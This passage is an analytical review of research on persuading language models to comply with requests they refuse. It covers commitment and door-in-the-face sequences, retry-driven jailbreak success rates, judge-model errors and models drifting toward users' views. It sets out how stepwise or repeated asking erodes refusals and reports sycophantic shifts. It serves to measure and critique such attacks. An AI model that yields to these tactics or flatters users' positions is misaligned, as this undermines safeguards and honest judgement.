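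The choice of substances limits the result in a different way. The team used a pilot to select substances for which models complied some of the time, so that compliance had room to rise. This selection doesn't create a false difference between the control and the treatment, because the team ran both again after the pilot. But compliance can't rise for a substance that models already discuss freely, and it might not rise for one that they always refuse to discuss. The 36-point gain therefore applies to requests on which models waver, and is a poor estimate for the requests that developers train models hardest to refuse. The 2025 drug request shows that a refusal rate near 100% can fall sharply, but it was a single request to a small, older model.

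Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the size of each effect depended on how they worded the principle. In the table, authority's gain fell from 66 points in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while social proof's rose from 11 to 19. A few words can make a large difference. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from an unknown woman to "your sister". The studies used essentially one wording for each principle, and another wording of authority might have done much better. The warning also applies to commitment, although commitment ranked first in both studies and in the analyses with additional requests. The safer conclusion is that a smaller related request reliably raised compliance in these experiments, by an amount that varied widely with the model and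 the target.

### Are newer models harder to persuade?

The overall gain fell from 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Knowledge at Wharton takes this as good news, writing that newer models "appear harder to sway". In its summary, the team also describes reasoning models as more resistant, but notes that the earlier study used an easier request.

Besides the models, almost everything else changed between the studies. The later study dropped the insult and used six systematically chosen substances instead of one drug that the team had picked by hand. It also used a three-level scale instead of a yes-or-no judgement. The team rewrote the prompts, partly because newer models sometimes recognised a tactic and resisted it. Two of the three new models came from companies whose models the 2025 study had not tested.

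The choice of requests can have a large effect on the gain. When the 2025 team kept GPT-4o mini and changed only the insults and drugs, the average gain dropped by 11 points, nearly half of the 23-point drop between the two studies.

Starting rates also limit how far compliance can rise. When direct requests succeeded 10% of the time, compliance could rise by at most 90 points, and commitment raised it by the full 90. When they succeeded 47% of the time, it could rise by at most 53 points, and commitment raised it by 36, or about two thirds of that. The drop in commitment's effect looks much smaller when measured as a share of the possible gain.

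Newer models may well be harder to persuade, and their tendency to spot tactics is some evidence for it. The drop in persuasion's effect from 39 to 16 points is weak evidence, though, because the newer study used different substances and a scale that counts partial answers. For the same reasons, the studies don't establish that models became worse at refusing direct requests, even though GPT-4o mini complied with 0.7% of direct requests for its drug and the newer models complied with 47% for theirs. The results also don't show how much reasoning helped, since every 2026 conversation had it switched on. A fair test would give old and new models the same requests in the same words, grade the replies by the same rule, and compare how much persuasion raises compliance.

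### How retries raise the success rate

Reported success rates are much higher for automated attacks that lead a model step by step from innocuous requests to harmful ones. Jordan cites averages of 84% to 94% for published methods of this kind. In these attacks, a program writes the user's messages, often with the help of another language model. It can read the replies and try again after a refusal.

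These figures are attack success rates, which differ from compliance rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate is normally the share of goals an attack reached, although its name suggests the share of attempts that worked. If an attack fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the goal counts as a success. In the Wharton studies, those ten conversations would have given a compliance rate of 10%.

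When attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 10% chance of complying on each of ten attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The model is no more likely to comply on the tenth attempt than on the first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

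Published comparisons have mixed the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 chances at each goal while the established one produced a single reply for scoring. They also tested the effect of retries without any attack, by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one reply that counted as a success. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Most of that attack's apparent strength could have come from the retries.

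The same problem affects attacks that work through several turns. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them under the same limits on turns, retries and other resources. Both the limits and the choice of judge substantially changed the success rates and altered the ranking of the attacks. A high score for a multi-turn attack may therefore reflect generous limits as much as the effect of asking in steps.

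The 65% figure assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, but some are much easier than others. Suppose the average chance is still 10%, but half the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. After ten attempts at each, about 45% of the requests will have succeeded. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts are made. Retries help most when many requests each have a small chance of success.

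Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into a formula. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals that an attack has still not reached is then roughly:

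C × N^(−α)

C is a constant, and α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero. The smaller α is, the less the attack gains from extra attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 points. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model, the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

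The other assumption is that attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that near-identical repeats, varied prompts and attacks that adapt to each reply produce different curves. A second try in the same conversation isn't independent of the first, because the model's input now includes its earlier refusal. A program can avoid this by starting again from an empty history or returning to an earlier point in the conversation. Someone asking a neighbour for a favour can't do this, because the neighbour will remember having said no.

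### How judges change the success rate

Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack on three small models that translated requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by one measure and 2.7% by another. The first measure counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a judge model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 final replies they examined from one of the models, 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or doing what it asked.

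Judge models' mistakes can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both sides. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each comply half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge tends to count non-compliant replies as compliant for one model and to miss compliance by the other, it can report compliance rates of 60% and 46%. The same distortion could affect a comparison of direct and stepwise requests to a single model. A reply that follows an earlier answer may be longer or carry fewer warnings, and the judge may be more likely to count such replies as compliant.

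*A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* compared judge models with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and to plain harmful requests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They would do better on ordinary replies, because people labelled only replies that another judge model had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Still, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies, about 22%, as harmful.

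False successes matter more when an attack can retry. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as compliance, and an attack makes 100 attempts at each goal. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success per goal is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A model that refused every time would appear to have failed on most goals. The Wharton studies avoid this problem because they graded each conversation separately and never picked the best of many replies.

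### Two steps compared with two tries

A stepwise ask takes two messages, and a user could instead make the direct ask twice, in separate conversations. By the retry formula, at the 2026 rate of 47%, at least one of the two direct asks would succeed up to 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the stepwise ask. The stepwise ask therefore has an advantage of at least 11 points over the same number of direct messages, rather than the 36 points it has over a single direct ask. The advantage is larger than 11 points because compliance varied a lot between substances and models, and a second try adds little where the first was almost certain to succeed or fail. With three direct asks, at least one would succeed up to 85% of the time, roughly the same as one stepwise ask.

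For the 2025 drug request, retrying is a much poorer substitute for the two-step sequence. The direct request worked 0.7% of the time, so a user would need to make it about 99 times for an even chance of at least one success, while the two-step sequence worked every time.

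## Does any earlier exchange help, or only certain ones?

In the Wharton studies' commitment test, the model first granted a smaller request of the same kind as the target request. Conversations can also start with a harmless question or a refusal, which often makes the model less likely to comply. The most direct evidence comes from Jordan, who in August 2026 put the same requests to nine models after different openings. Jordan focused on door-in-the-face, where a smaller request follows a refused larger one. This technique more than doubled compliance on some models and nearly eliminated it on another.

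### Asking people for too much first

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. They asked people to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 16.7% agreed. They first asked a second group to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. That group refused, and 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. A third group heard about both requests and could choose either. Only 25% chose the zoo trip, so hearing about the larger request can't explain most of the gain.

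Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity. The person asking has given way, so the other person feels they should too. A second experiment in the same paper tested whether asking twice would work as well. The first request was for a two-hour museum trip with the same young people, which is no bigger a favour than the zoo trip. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to both requests. Of 24 people, eight agreed to the museum trip, and seven of those eight also agreed to the zoo trip. Of the 16 who refused the museum trip, one agreed to the zoo trip. In total, a third of the group agreed to the zoo trip, the same share as among people who were asked only about the zoo.

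*Does social psychology persist over half a century* repeated this second experiment, which also had a door-in-the-face group, with 410 people in Cologne. A reader's notes on Hypothesis (2021), a web annotation service, quote the figures. After refusing the larger request, 51.3% agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 29.6% after a request of equal size and 37.9% with no earlier request. The gain over a direct request was about 13 percentage points, compared with 21 in the original version of that experiment and 33 in the better-known one. The Cologne team dropped anyone who accepted the larger request. This removed some of the most willing people from one group only, so it probably makes the technique look slightly weaker than it is.

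The team argued in a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that its results support reciprocity. The effect of timing is harder to explain by reciprocity. Arnie Cann and colleagues (1975) asked people to hand out 15 road-safety brochures, and 62% agreed with no earlier request. Nearly 90% agreed right after refusing a larger request, but only half did when the second call came seven to ten days later. People return other favours after much longer than a week. Guilt about refusing probably fades faster than a sense of obligation, so guilt may be the better explanation.

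Across the literature, the door-in-the-face effect is small. Thomas Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found that using the technique had an average correlation of 0.14 with people saying yes and 0.08 with people doing what they were asked. When about half of people comply, those correlations correspond to gains of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points. The better-known zoo experiment works out to a correlation of about 0.35.

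The technique can also backfire. In Snyder and Cunningham's *To comply or not comply* (1975), people turned down a 50-question telephone survey, and a different organisation then asked them to answer 30 questions. Only 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier request. After an eight-question survey, 51.9% agreed. The second organisation had made no concession for people to reciprocate. But the groups were small, and the drop amounts to three or four people.

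Even with a single requester, the result may depend on what people conclude from their own refusal. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments in which people rejected an extreme request to help others. Those who were thinking abstractly then rated themselves as more selfish than those who were thinking concretely did. People who have just decided that they are selfish have little reason to grant the next favour.

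Magdalena Paska (2002) found that people were less likely to agree to a small request after refusing a larger one when many people would think the requests wrong. She asked drivers to sign a petition to remove a supermarket's disabled parking spaces, and 37.5% signed. Among drivers who had first refused to collect signatures for it, only 12.5% signed. A person who refuses because the cause is bad has the same reason to refuse a smaller contribution to it.

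### The same question after different openings

Jordan's 60 target requests all ask for a negative judgement about a class of real institutions. One asks for an opinion on which single advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asks for a ranking of every agency, presented as objective fact, along with an insult for people who dispute it. The warm-up question asks what services advertising agencies commonly offer.

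In the fourth condition, the model first receives the larger version of a question on an unrelated topic, such as airlines. This tests whether refusing any request has an effect, even when the next request can't be a retreat from it. In all four conditions, the model writes its own replies.

The table gives the compliance rates. The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate run. Jordan also repeated the direct asks and the related refusals in that run, and their rates were within about two points of those in the table.

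| Model | Direct ask | After a warm-up | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version | Larger version compared with direct ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
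| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

Door-in-the-face raised compliance in four of the five Anthropic models. It lowered compliance in the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and in the larger OpenAI and Google models. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance.

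Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make the clearest comparison because they began at similar rates and then moved in opposite directions on the same questions. Their effects differed by 59.5 points, and the difference favoured Opus 5 on 50 of the 60 questions and Gemini on one. So a few odd questions don't explain the reversal, and neither does one model having much more room to rise.

Jordan attributes the split to developer and model family rather than to size or capability. The table partly supports this. Of Anthropic's five models, only the smallest became less compliant, while at OpenAI and Google compliance fell most in the larger models, so no single rule about size fits both patterns. But nine models from three companies are too few to tell which part of a family's training matters.

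The choice of questions also favours Anthropic somewhat. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four direct tries. The experiment then measured its direct compliance rate again, so the selection can't have created the 36.5-point gain. But the questions still sit near the line between what Opus 5 answers and what it refuses, and that line may be elsewhere for other models. GPT-5.6 sol answered 26 of the 60 questions every time when asked directly, so its compliance on those could not rise. On the other 34, its compliance still fell by 13.5 points.

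Both judge models called Opus 5's reply to the larger request a plain refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the rest, it gave part of the ranking, and occasionally all of it. It complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a plain refusal and at least 97% of the time after any other reply. A model that has already ranked several agencies has more or less answered which is worst, so that sequence resembles foot-in-the-door as much as door-in-the-face.

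Jordan checked how much this mattered by counting only the conversations with a plain refusal and comparing each question with its own direct rate. The gain was then 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting, so most of Opus 5's gain remains when the model has refused.

### A harmless question first

The warm-up, a factual question about the same kind of institution, lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant on seven. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied with direct requests so rarely that their rates could hardly fall. Haiku 4.5 went from complying in nearly a third of conversations to almost none.

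This rules out one simple explanation of the Wharton result, that models comply more after answering any question. The choice of baseline also matters for more than GPT-5.6 sol, whose 15.5-point loss looks like a small gain when measured against the warm-up. A researcher who treated the warm-up as a neutral baseline would conclude that the technique raised compliance on all nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it removed nearly all compliance.

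It isn't clear why a harmless question would do this. Perhaps a factual exchange about funeral homes makes an unsupported accusation against one of them look out of place, but Jordan didn't test that. The effect seems to depend on the type of request. When Jordan repeated the comparison with requests from public test sets, the warm-up made no difference or raised compliance slightly.

### Refusing something else first

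After refusing an unrelated request, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear change, and the other five models complied less often. All nine complied more often after refusing a larger version of the target question than after refusing an unrelated request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. The difference was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini almost never complied after either kind of refusal.

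Jordan used the same 60 large requests in both conditions, each the same number of times, so the models refused them at nearly identical rates. The two conditions differ only in whether the final question is a smaller version of what the model has just refused. This allows a simple split of the total effect:

effect of door-in-the-face = (unrelated refusal − direct ask) + (related refusal − unrelated refusal)

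The first bracket is the effect of having refused something, and the second is the extra effect of retreating from that particular request. In the run that included unrelated refusals, Opus 5 gained 16.8 points from the first and 21.5 from the second, for a total of 38.3. Haiku 4.5 lost 30.5 points from the first and gained 12.3 from the second, for a total of −18.2. Retreating raised compliance in both models. Their totals differ so much because an earlier refusal made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Haiku 4.5 much less likely.

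Jordan calls the second part a concession premium. That name may be too strong, because an unrelated refusal also involves a change of subject. A model that has just refused to rank airlines may respond differently to a question about advertising agencies because the topic has changed. The warm-up can't rule this out, since it stays on topic and gets an answer. Jordan acknowledges that separating the effect of changing the subject from the effect of refusing would have required also testing a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

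Other evidence suggests that refusals tend to follow refusals. Jordan cites a 2025 study of multi-turn attacks in several languages, which succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that gap must come from the requests themselves, because a model would probably refuse later what it refuses at the outset. Jordan's experiment avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same final questions after different openings.

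### What the request asks the model to produce

The gains disappeared when Jordan turned to requests from public test sets (benchmarks) that models refuse. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six of the models, set aside the openly harmful ones, and retried each refused prompt four times. The models kept refusing most of them. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% got a mixture of refusals and answers, though these shares depend heavily on how one treats replies on which the two judges disagreed. The test used only the prompts with mixed replies.

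On these requests, door-in-the-face didn't significantly raise compliance on any of the six models. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. On Opus 5, where the technique had worked well before, compliance fell by 13.3 points, although with only 30 prompts that fall could be due to chance. When Jordan counted only the conversations in which the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 points on Gemini 3 Flash.

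According to Jordan, the 60 questions ask only for a judgement in words, while most of the refused benchmark requests ask for something the user could put to use, such as instructions, computer code or a message ready to send. Among prompts on which two labelling models agreed, 91.7% asked for something usable.

To test whether this mattered, Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content as requests to explain the same topic. For instance, a request to write a fake product review might become a request to explain how fake reviews mislead shoppers. Jordan then sent each rewritten request four times as a direct ask. The models answered 263 of the 265 all four times. Based on how often they had refused the originals, they would have done so for about 29 if rewriting had made no difference. Counting any disagreement between the judges as a failure lowered the total from 263 to 257.

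These rewrites give the user an explanation instead of what they first asked for, so they aren't a way around the refusals. They do show that the type of output requested can matter far more than anything said beforehand. No opening in Jordan's experiment came close to turning prompts that were refused only some of the time into ones that were almost always answered. Jordan had no control group of rewrites that changed the wording but still asked for usable content. Rewording alone can sometimes remove a refusal, so it may explain part of the improvement. The rewrites also covered only prompts that benchmark designers had classed as benign or controversial.

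The rewriting result applies to direct requests. There is weaker evidence that the type of output also determines whether door-in-the-face works. In a further set of benchmark requests, the technique raised compliance by 20.5 points when the request was for a judgement or explanation and lowered it by 11.7 points when it was for usable content. These effect sizes are very uncertain because Jordan ran each conversation only once and combined the results from six models. In a more careful test on Haiku 4.5, compliance rose from 16.4% to 27.6% for explanations and fell from 27.6% to 19.2% for usable content, but neither change was statistically significant. Asking for a judgement also isn't enough to ensure a gain, since all 60 original questions asked for one and the technique still failed on five of the nine models.

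Some benchmark refusals come from a separate classifier, a program Anthropic runs that can stop a request before or during Opus 5's reply. The classifier stopped 794 of the benchmark prompts, while Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals. Jordan excluded the blocked prompts from the comparisons, reasoning that only the model's own refusals can change in response to the conversation. A refusal rate that combines the two would therefore be a poor measure of how easily a conversation could shift the model.

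### When the first answer is of the same kind

Meincke and colleagues also tested three of Jordan's models in the Wharton experiment, where they made an easier request before one of the same form about a regulated substance. GPT-5 mini is a particularly good comparison because both experiments used the same fixed version. The share of its replies that weren't refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8% after the easier request. In Jordan's experiment, its compliance fell by 34.5 points after a warm-up and rose by a statistically insignificant 5.2 points after it had refused a larger version of the request.

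| Model | After granting an easier request of the same kind (Wharton) | After a warm-up (Jordan) | After refusing the larger version (Jordan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 points | −34.5 points | +5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 | −10.5 | −2.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 | −29.5 | −16.0 |

In both the Wharton sequence and the warm-up, the model answers a question on a closely related subject before the target request, but the results are opposite on all three models. The obvious difference is that the first Wharton request is for the same type of answer as the target request, whereas Jordan's warm-up is a question about a fact and the target is a request for an accusation. This suggests that an earlier answer helps if it is an example of what the user wants next, and that a shared topic isn't enough.

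The comparison can't prove this, because the Wharton team asked for instructions and Jordan asked for opinions, and Jordan's results show that the effect of a warm-up changes with the type of request. The scoring also differed, since the Wharton figures include partial answers and Jordan's don't, and the Wharton judge was GPT-5 mini itself. Jordan also describes the earlier compliance in the Wharton sequence as scripted, whereas the models in Jordan's experiment wrote all their own replies.

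A proper test would keep Jordan's 60 questions but first ask the model for a milder judgement of the same sort, such as which advertising agency makes the dullest adverts. If this raised compliance above the rate for direct requests, while the factual warm-up still lowered it, the kind of answer the model gave first would be the likely cause. The size of the gain would probably vary between models. Among the seven persuasion principles that the Wharton team tried, starting with an easier request ranked first on average but only fifth on Haiku 4.5.

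### What the refusal covered

Jordan's explanation for the door-in-the-face results is that a model tends to stick to the position in its last reply, so the outcome depends on how much its refusal covered. A model that refuses to rank every advertising agency because it has no objective basis for a ranking can still name one as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. But if a model refuses to write something because the text itself would be harmful, the same objection applies to a shorter version. Paska's drivers were in much the same position when they were asked to sign a petition after refusing to collect signatures for it.

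The reasons models gave for refusing fit this explanation. Two AI agents read a direct refusal for each of the 60 questions without seeing the experiment's results. They agreed in 53 cases that the model had refused because it lacked the knowledge to judge, and in no case that it had refused because answering would be wrong. In a separate sample of 20 benchmark refusals, a single agent classed all 20 as moral objections.

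Before the main experiment, Jordan predicted that Opus 5 would comply after refusals of the first type and keep refusing after refusals of the second. The experiment couldn't test this, because the 60 questions produced no clear moral refusals. The contrast with the benchmarks is consistent with the prediction, but the benchmark requests differ from the 60 questions in many other ways.

The explanation also doesn't account for the largest difference in the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same requests as Opus 5, and going from a full ranking to a single opinion was just as much of a retreat, yet Gemini almost stopped complying. Jordan attributes this to a second factor, a reaction to earlier refusals that varies by model family. That describes the pattern accurately but doesn't explain its cause. Gemini's refusals may have been worded more broadly and so covered the smaller request too,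 in which case the first explanation could then account for the result.

Another possibility is that some models recognise the tactic and resist it. Jordan rejects this because none of the 5,400 final replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned persuasion or a compliance tactic. That is only moderate evidence, because a search of final replies could miss signs of recognition in a model's reasoning, which a user may never see. When models in the Wharton experiment recognised flattery, they sometimes said so in their reasoning.

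Refusals often end with an offer to do something else, but these offers don't seem to explain why the smaller request succeeds. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger request with such an offer, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In the benchmark data, the odds of success were much higher when the offer already covered the smaller request, but this link disappeared once Jordan controlled for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger version. A matching offer also didn't lead to usable content in any of the five cases where it could have made a difference.

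Jordan suggests testing the offers directly by placing the same refusal in the conversation with and without an offer at the end. The same method could test the main explanation. A researcher could write one refusal in which the model objects only to claiming objective truth and another in which it objects to criticising companies at all, then follow both with the same question. If the explanation is right, compliance should be higher after the narrow refusal. The test would also show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro responds to what its refusal covered or just to having refused.

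The existing results come from one family of English questions and the August 2026 versions of nine models. Developers could update eight of these models without changing their names, so a later run might give different rates.

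## Can several small steps move a model further than one large one?

Most of the experiments so far put a single exchange before the target request. A user could instead make a long series of requests, each going only slightly further than the last. An idea from social psychology suggests why that might work. In 1961, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that people judge a new view by its distance from their own. People may move toward views within a range they find tolerable, called the latitude of acceptance, and tend to reject views outside it.

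Small steps have an advantage if the range moves along with the person. Suppose someone who opposes all speed limits in their town rejects an argument for a low limit everywhere, but accepts one for a low limit outside the school. A limit on all residential streets is now fairly close to their view, and if they accept that, a limit everywhere may be too. But the range may also stay where it was, with the person treating the school as an exception and opposing every other limit as firmly as before.

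### Eight models and 78 dilemmas

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether language models respond to distance in this way by giving eight models 78 moral dilemmas with no correct answer. In one, a hospital short of beds must choose whether to first treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered each dilemma with one digit, from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second).

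A language model computes a probability for each digit before it prints one, so a single reply can show how likely the model was to give each of the seven answers. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Wang and Koch asked it each question 20 times and counted how often it gave each answer.

They then put the dilemma to the model again, along with its most likely earlier answer and a one- or two-sentence argument for a different position. The distance, d, is the number of scale points between that answer and the position argued for. To measure the effect, they calculated the model's average position, with each answer weighted by its probability, before and after the argument:

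fraction of the gap closed = movement of the average position toward the argument ÷ d

A value of 1 means the model's average position moved the whole way, and 0 means it did not move. The table's last column gives the distance with the clearest change in the trend of models adopting the exact position argued for.

| Model | Gap closed, argument up to 2 scale points away | Gap closed, argument 4 or more away | Threshold |
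|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% | 3.6 |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% | Unclear |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% | 3.5 |

Six of the eight models closed 31% to 50% of the gap to a nearby view, but only 7% to 24% of the gap to a distant one. This drop was statistically significant for all six except Qwen-3.7-Max. Distance made almost no difference to Qwen-2.5, while DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to nearby views and moved much more for distant ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's likelihood of adopting the position peaked at its threshold and then fell.

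For GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, adoption of the exact position falls as distance grows and is about zero beyond the threshold. The threshold is therefore closer to the point where acceptance runs out than to a sudden change. Wang and Koch conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views than older ones. The evidence is thin because only two of the newer models have a clear threshold and the margins of error overlap with those of older models.

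Arguing for a distant answer still made Sonnet 4.5 less sure of its original answer, but did not lead it to adopt the new one. When the new answer was four scale points away, the probability of the original answer fell by 34.5 percentage points, while the probability of the new answer rose by only 0.2.

### Is distance really the cause?

Wang and Koch checked whether the effect of distance arose because distant positions were argued less well. They had Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for qualities such as persuasiveness, without telling it how distant each position was. Taking these ratings into account, along with length and emotional tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. They also had GPT-4o write five new sets of arguments for 20 of the dilemmas and tested four models on each set. The effect ran in the same direction in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and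 set.

In another check, rewording the dilemmas without adding any argument changed a model's most likely answer in a quarter to a half of cases. Most models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, but a model's position on any one dilemma is evidently not very stable.

The comparison between near and far arguments also does not separate distance from how extreme the model's starting view was. The number of trials at each distance shows that the arguments supported either the midpoint of the scale or a position on the other side of it. A model that started at 7 therefore never received an argument for a position less than three points away. All the nearby arguments went to models with more moderate views, which may be easier to change whatever the distance.

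Comparing arguments three and four scale points away is fairer, because the models received both for nearly every dilemma. In six of the eight models, arguments four points away raised the probability of the position they supported by less than arguments three points away did. For Sonnet 4.5, the gain shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 0.2. The gain was the same at both distances for Phi-4 and larger at four points for DeepSeek-V3.2. So distance seems to matter for most of the models, even when the starting views are the same.

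Simulations in which models play the users of a social network suggest that a latitude of acceptance is common in these models but not universal. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), models were most likely to change their opinion when the other view was a moderate distance from their own. At the greatest possible distance, the chance of a change was 17% for a DeepSeek model, 24% for GPT-4o mini and 8% for GPT-4.1 mini. But in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), Llama agents usually moved toward an opponent's view however far away it was.

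### From position 2 toward position 6

Suppose a model starts at position 2 and a user wants it at position 6. Using the figures for the six models that follow the main pattern, one argument for position 6, four scale points away, would move it:

4 × 0.07 to 4 × 0.24 = 0.28 to 0.96 scale points

Two successive arguments, each two scale points from the model's current position, would move it:

2 × (2 × 0.31) to 2 × (2 × 0.50) = about 1.2 to 2.0 scale points

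This is an inference, because Wang and Koch tested only single arguments. It holds only if the model's new position becomes the starting point for the next argument. The model would then be at about 3.2 to 4.0, well short of 6, and the second argument would have to support a position of about 4.6 to 5.0. An argument for position 6 would still be at least three scale points away at that stage.

The calculation also compares two small-step messages with only one large-step message. If a second argument for position 6 worked as well as the first, two large steps would move GPT-4o by about 0.6 scale points, compared with 1.2 for two small ones. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 would also move nearly twice as far in small steps. Phi-4 and Qwen-3.7-Max would move only slightly further in small steps, and GPT-5.4-mini would move slightly further in large ones. When the distance doubles, small steps move a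 model further only if the fraction of the gap closed falls by more than half.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the model's starting point moves. Its new position would exist only as an earlier answer in the conversation, and that answer might have little influence on later ones. In another experiment, Wang and Koch found that newer models were generally much less likely than older ones to adopt a position just because the prompt labeled it as their own previous answer.

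### The same arguments one at a time or all together

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) directly compared a series of turns with a single message. It used 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the Great Schism between the Catholic and Orthodox churches was a good religious event. Each question came with three to seven short arguments for the same side.

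In one condition, the model received all the arguments in a single paragraph and then answered the question. In the other, each argument had its own turn, and Cisneros-Velarde wrote the model's agreement with each one into the conversation history. The table shows how often a model that had been neutral or opposed switched to the position the arguments supported.

| Model | Yes/no answer: one at a time | Yes/no answer: all together | Agree/disagree answer: one at a time | Agree/disagree answer: all together |
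|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |

When the models had to answer yes or no, presenting the arguments one at a time never worked better than presenting them all at once, and it worked far worse for GPT-OSS-120B. It worked better for three of the five models when they had to write "I agree" or "I disagree", and for four of the five when the prompt stated the view and asked whether the model agreed. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a history of personal agreement matters more when the final answer is also phrased personally. With 30 questions, a single question shifts a rate by 3.3 percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

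The agreements alone were usually not enough. In three of the five models, when the answers were "I agree", replacing the arguments with ones from a different question removed nearly all of the gain from separate turns. So the content of the steps mattered, but splitting it up had no consistent benefit. The experiment doesn't test the latitude of acceptance, though, because the arguments didn't start near the model's view and move gradually away from it.

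### What happens over longer conversations?

Models often change their stated views when someone keeps arguing with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) analysed 300 five-turn conversations and found that the model held the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 44.0% of the conversations where the user took a side, the model did not start on that side but ended on it. Typically, the model started out balanced and drifted toward the user's position.

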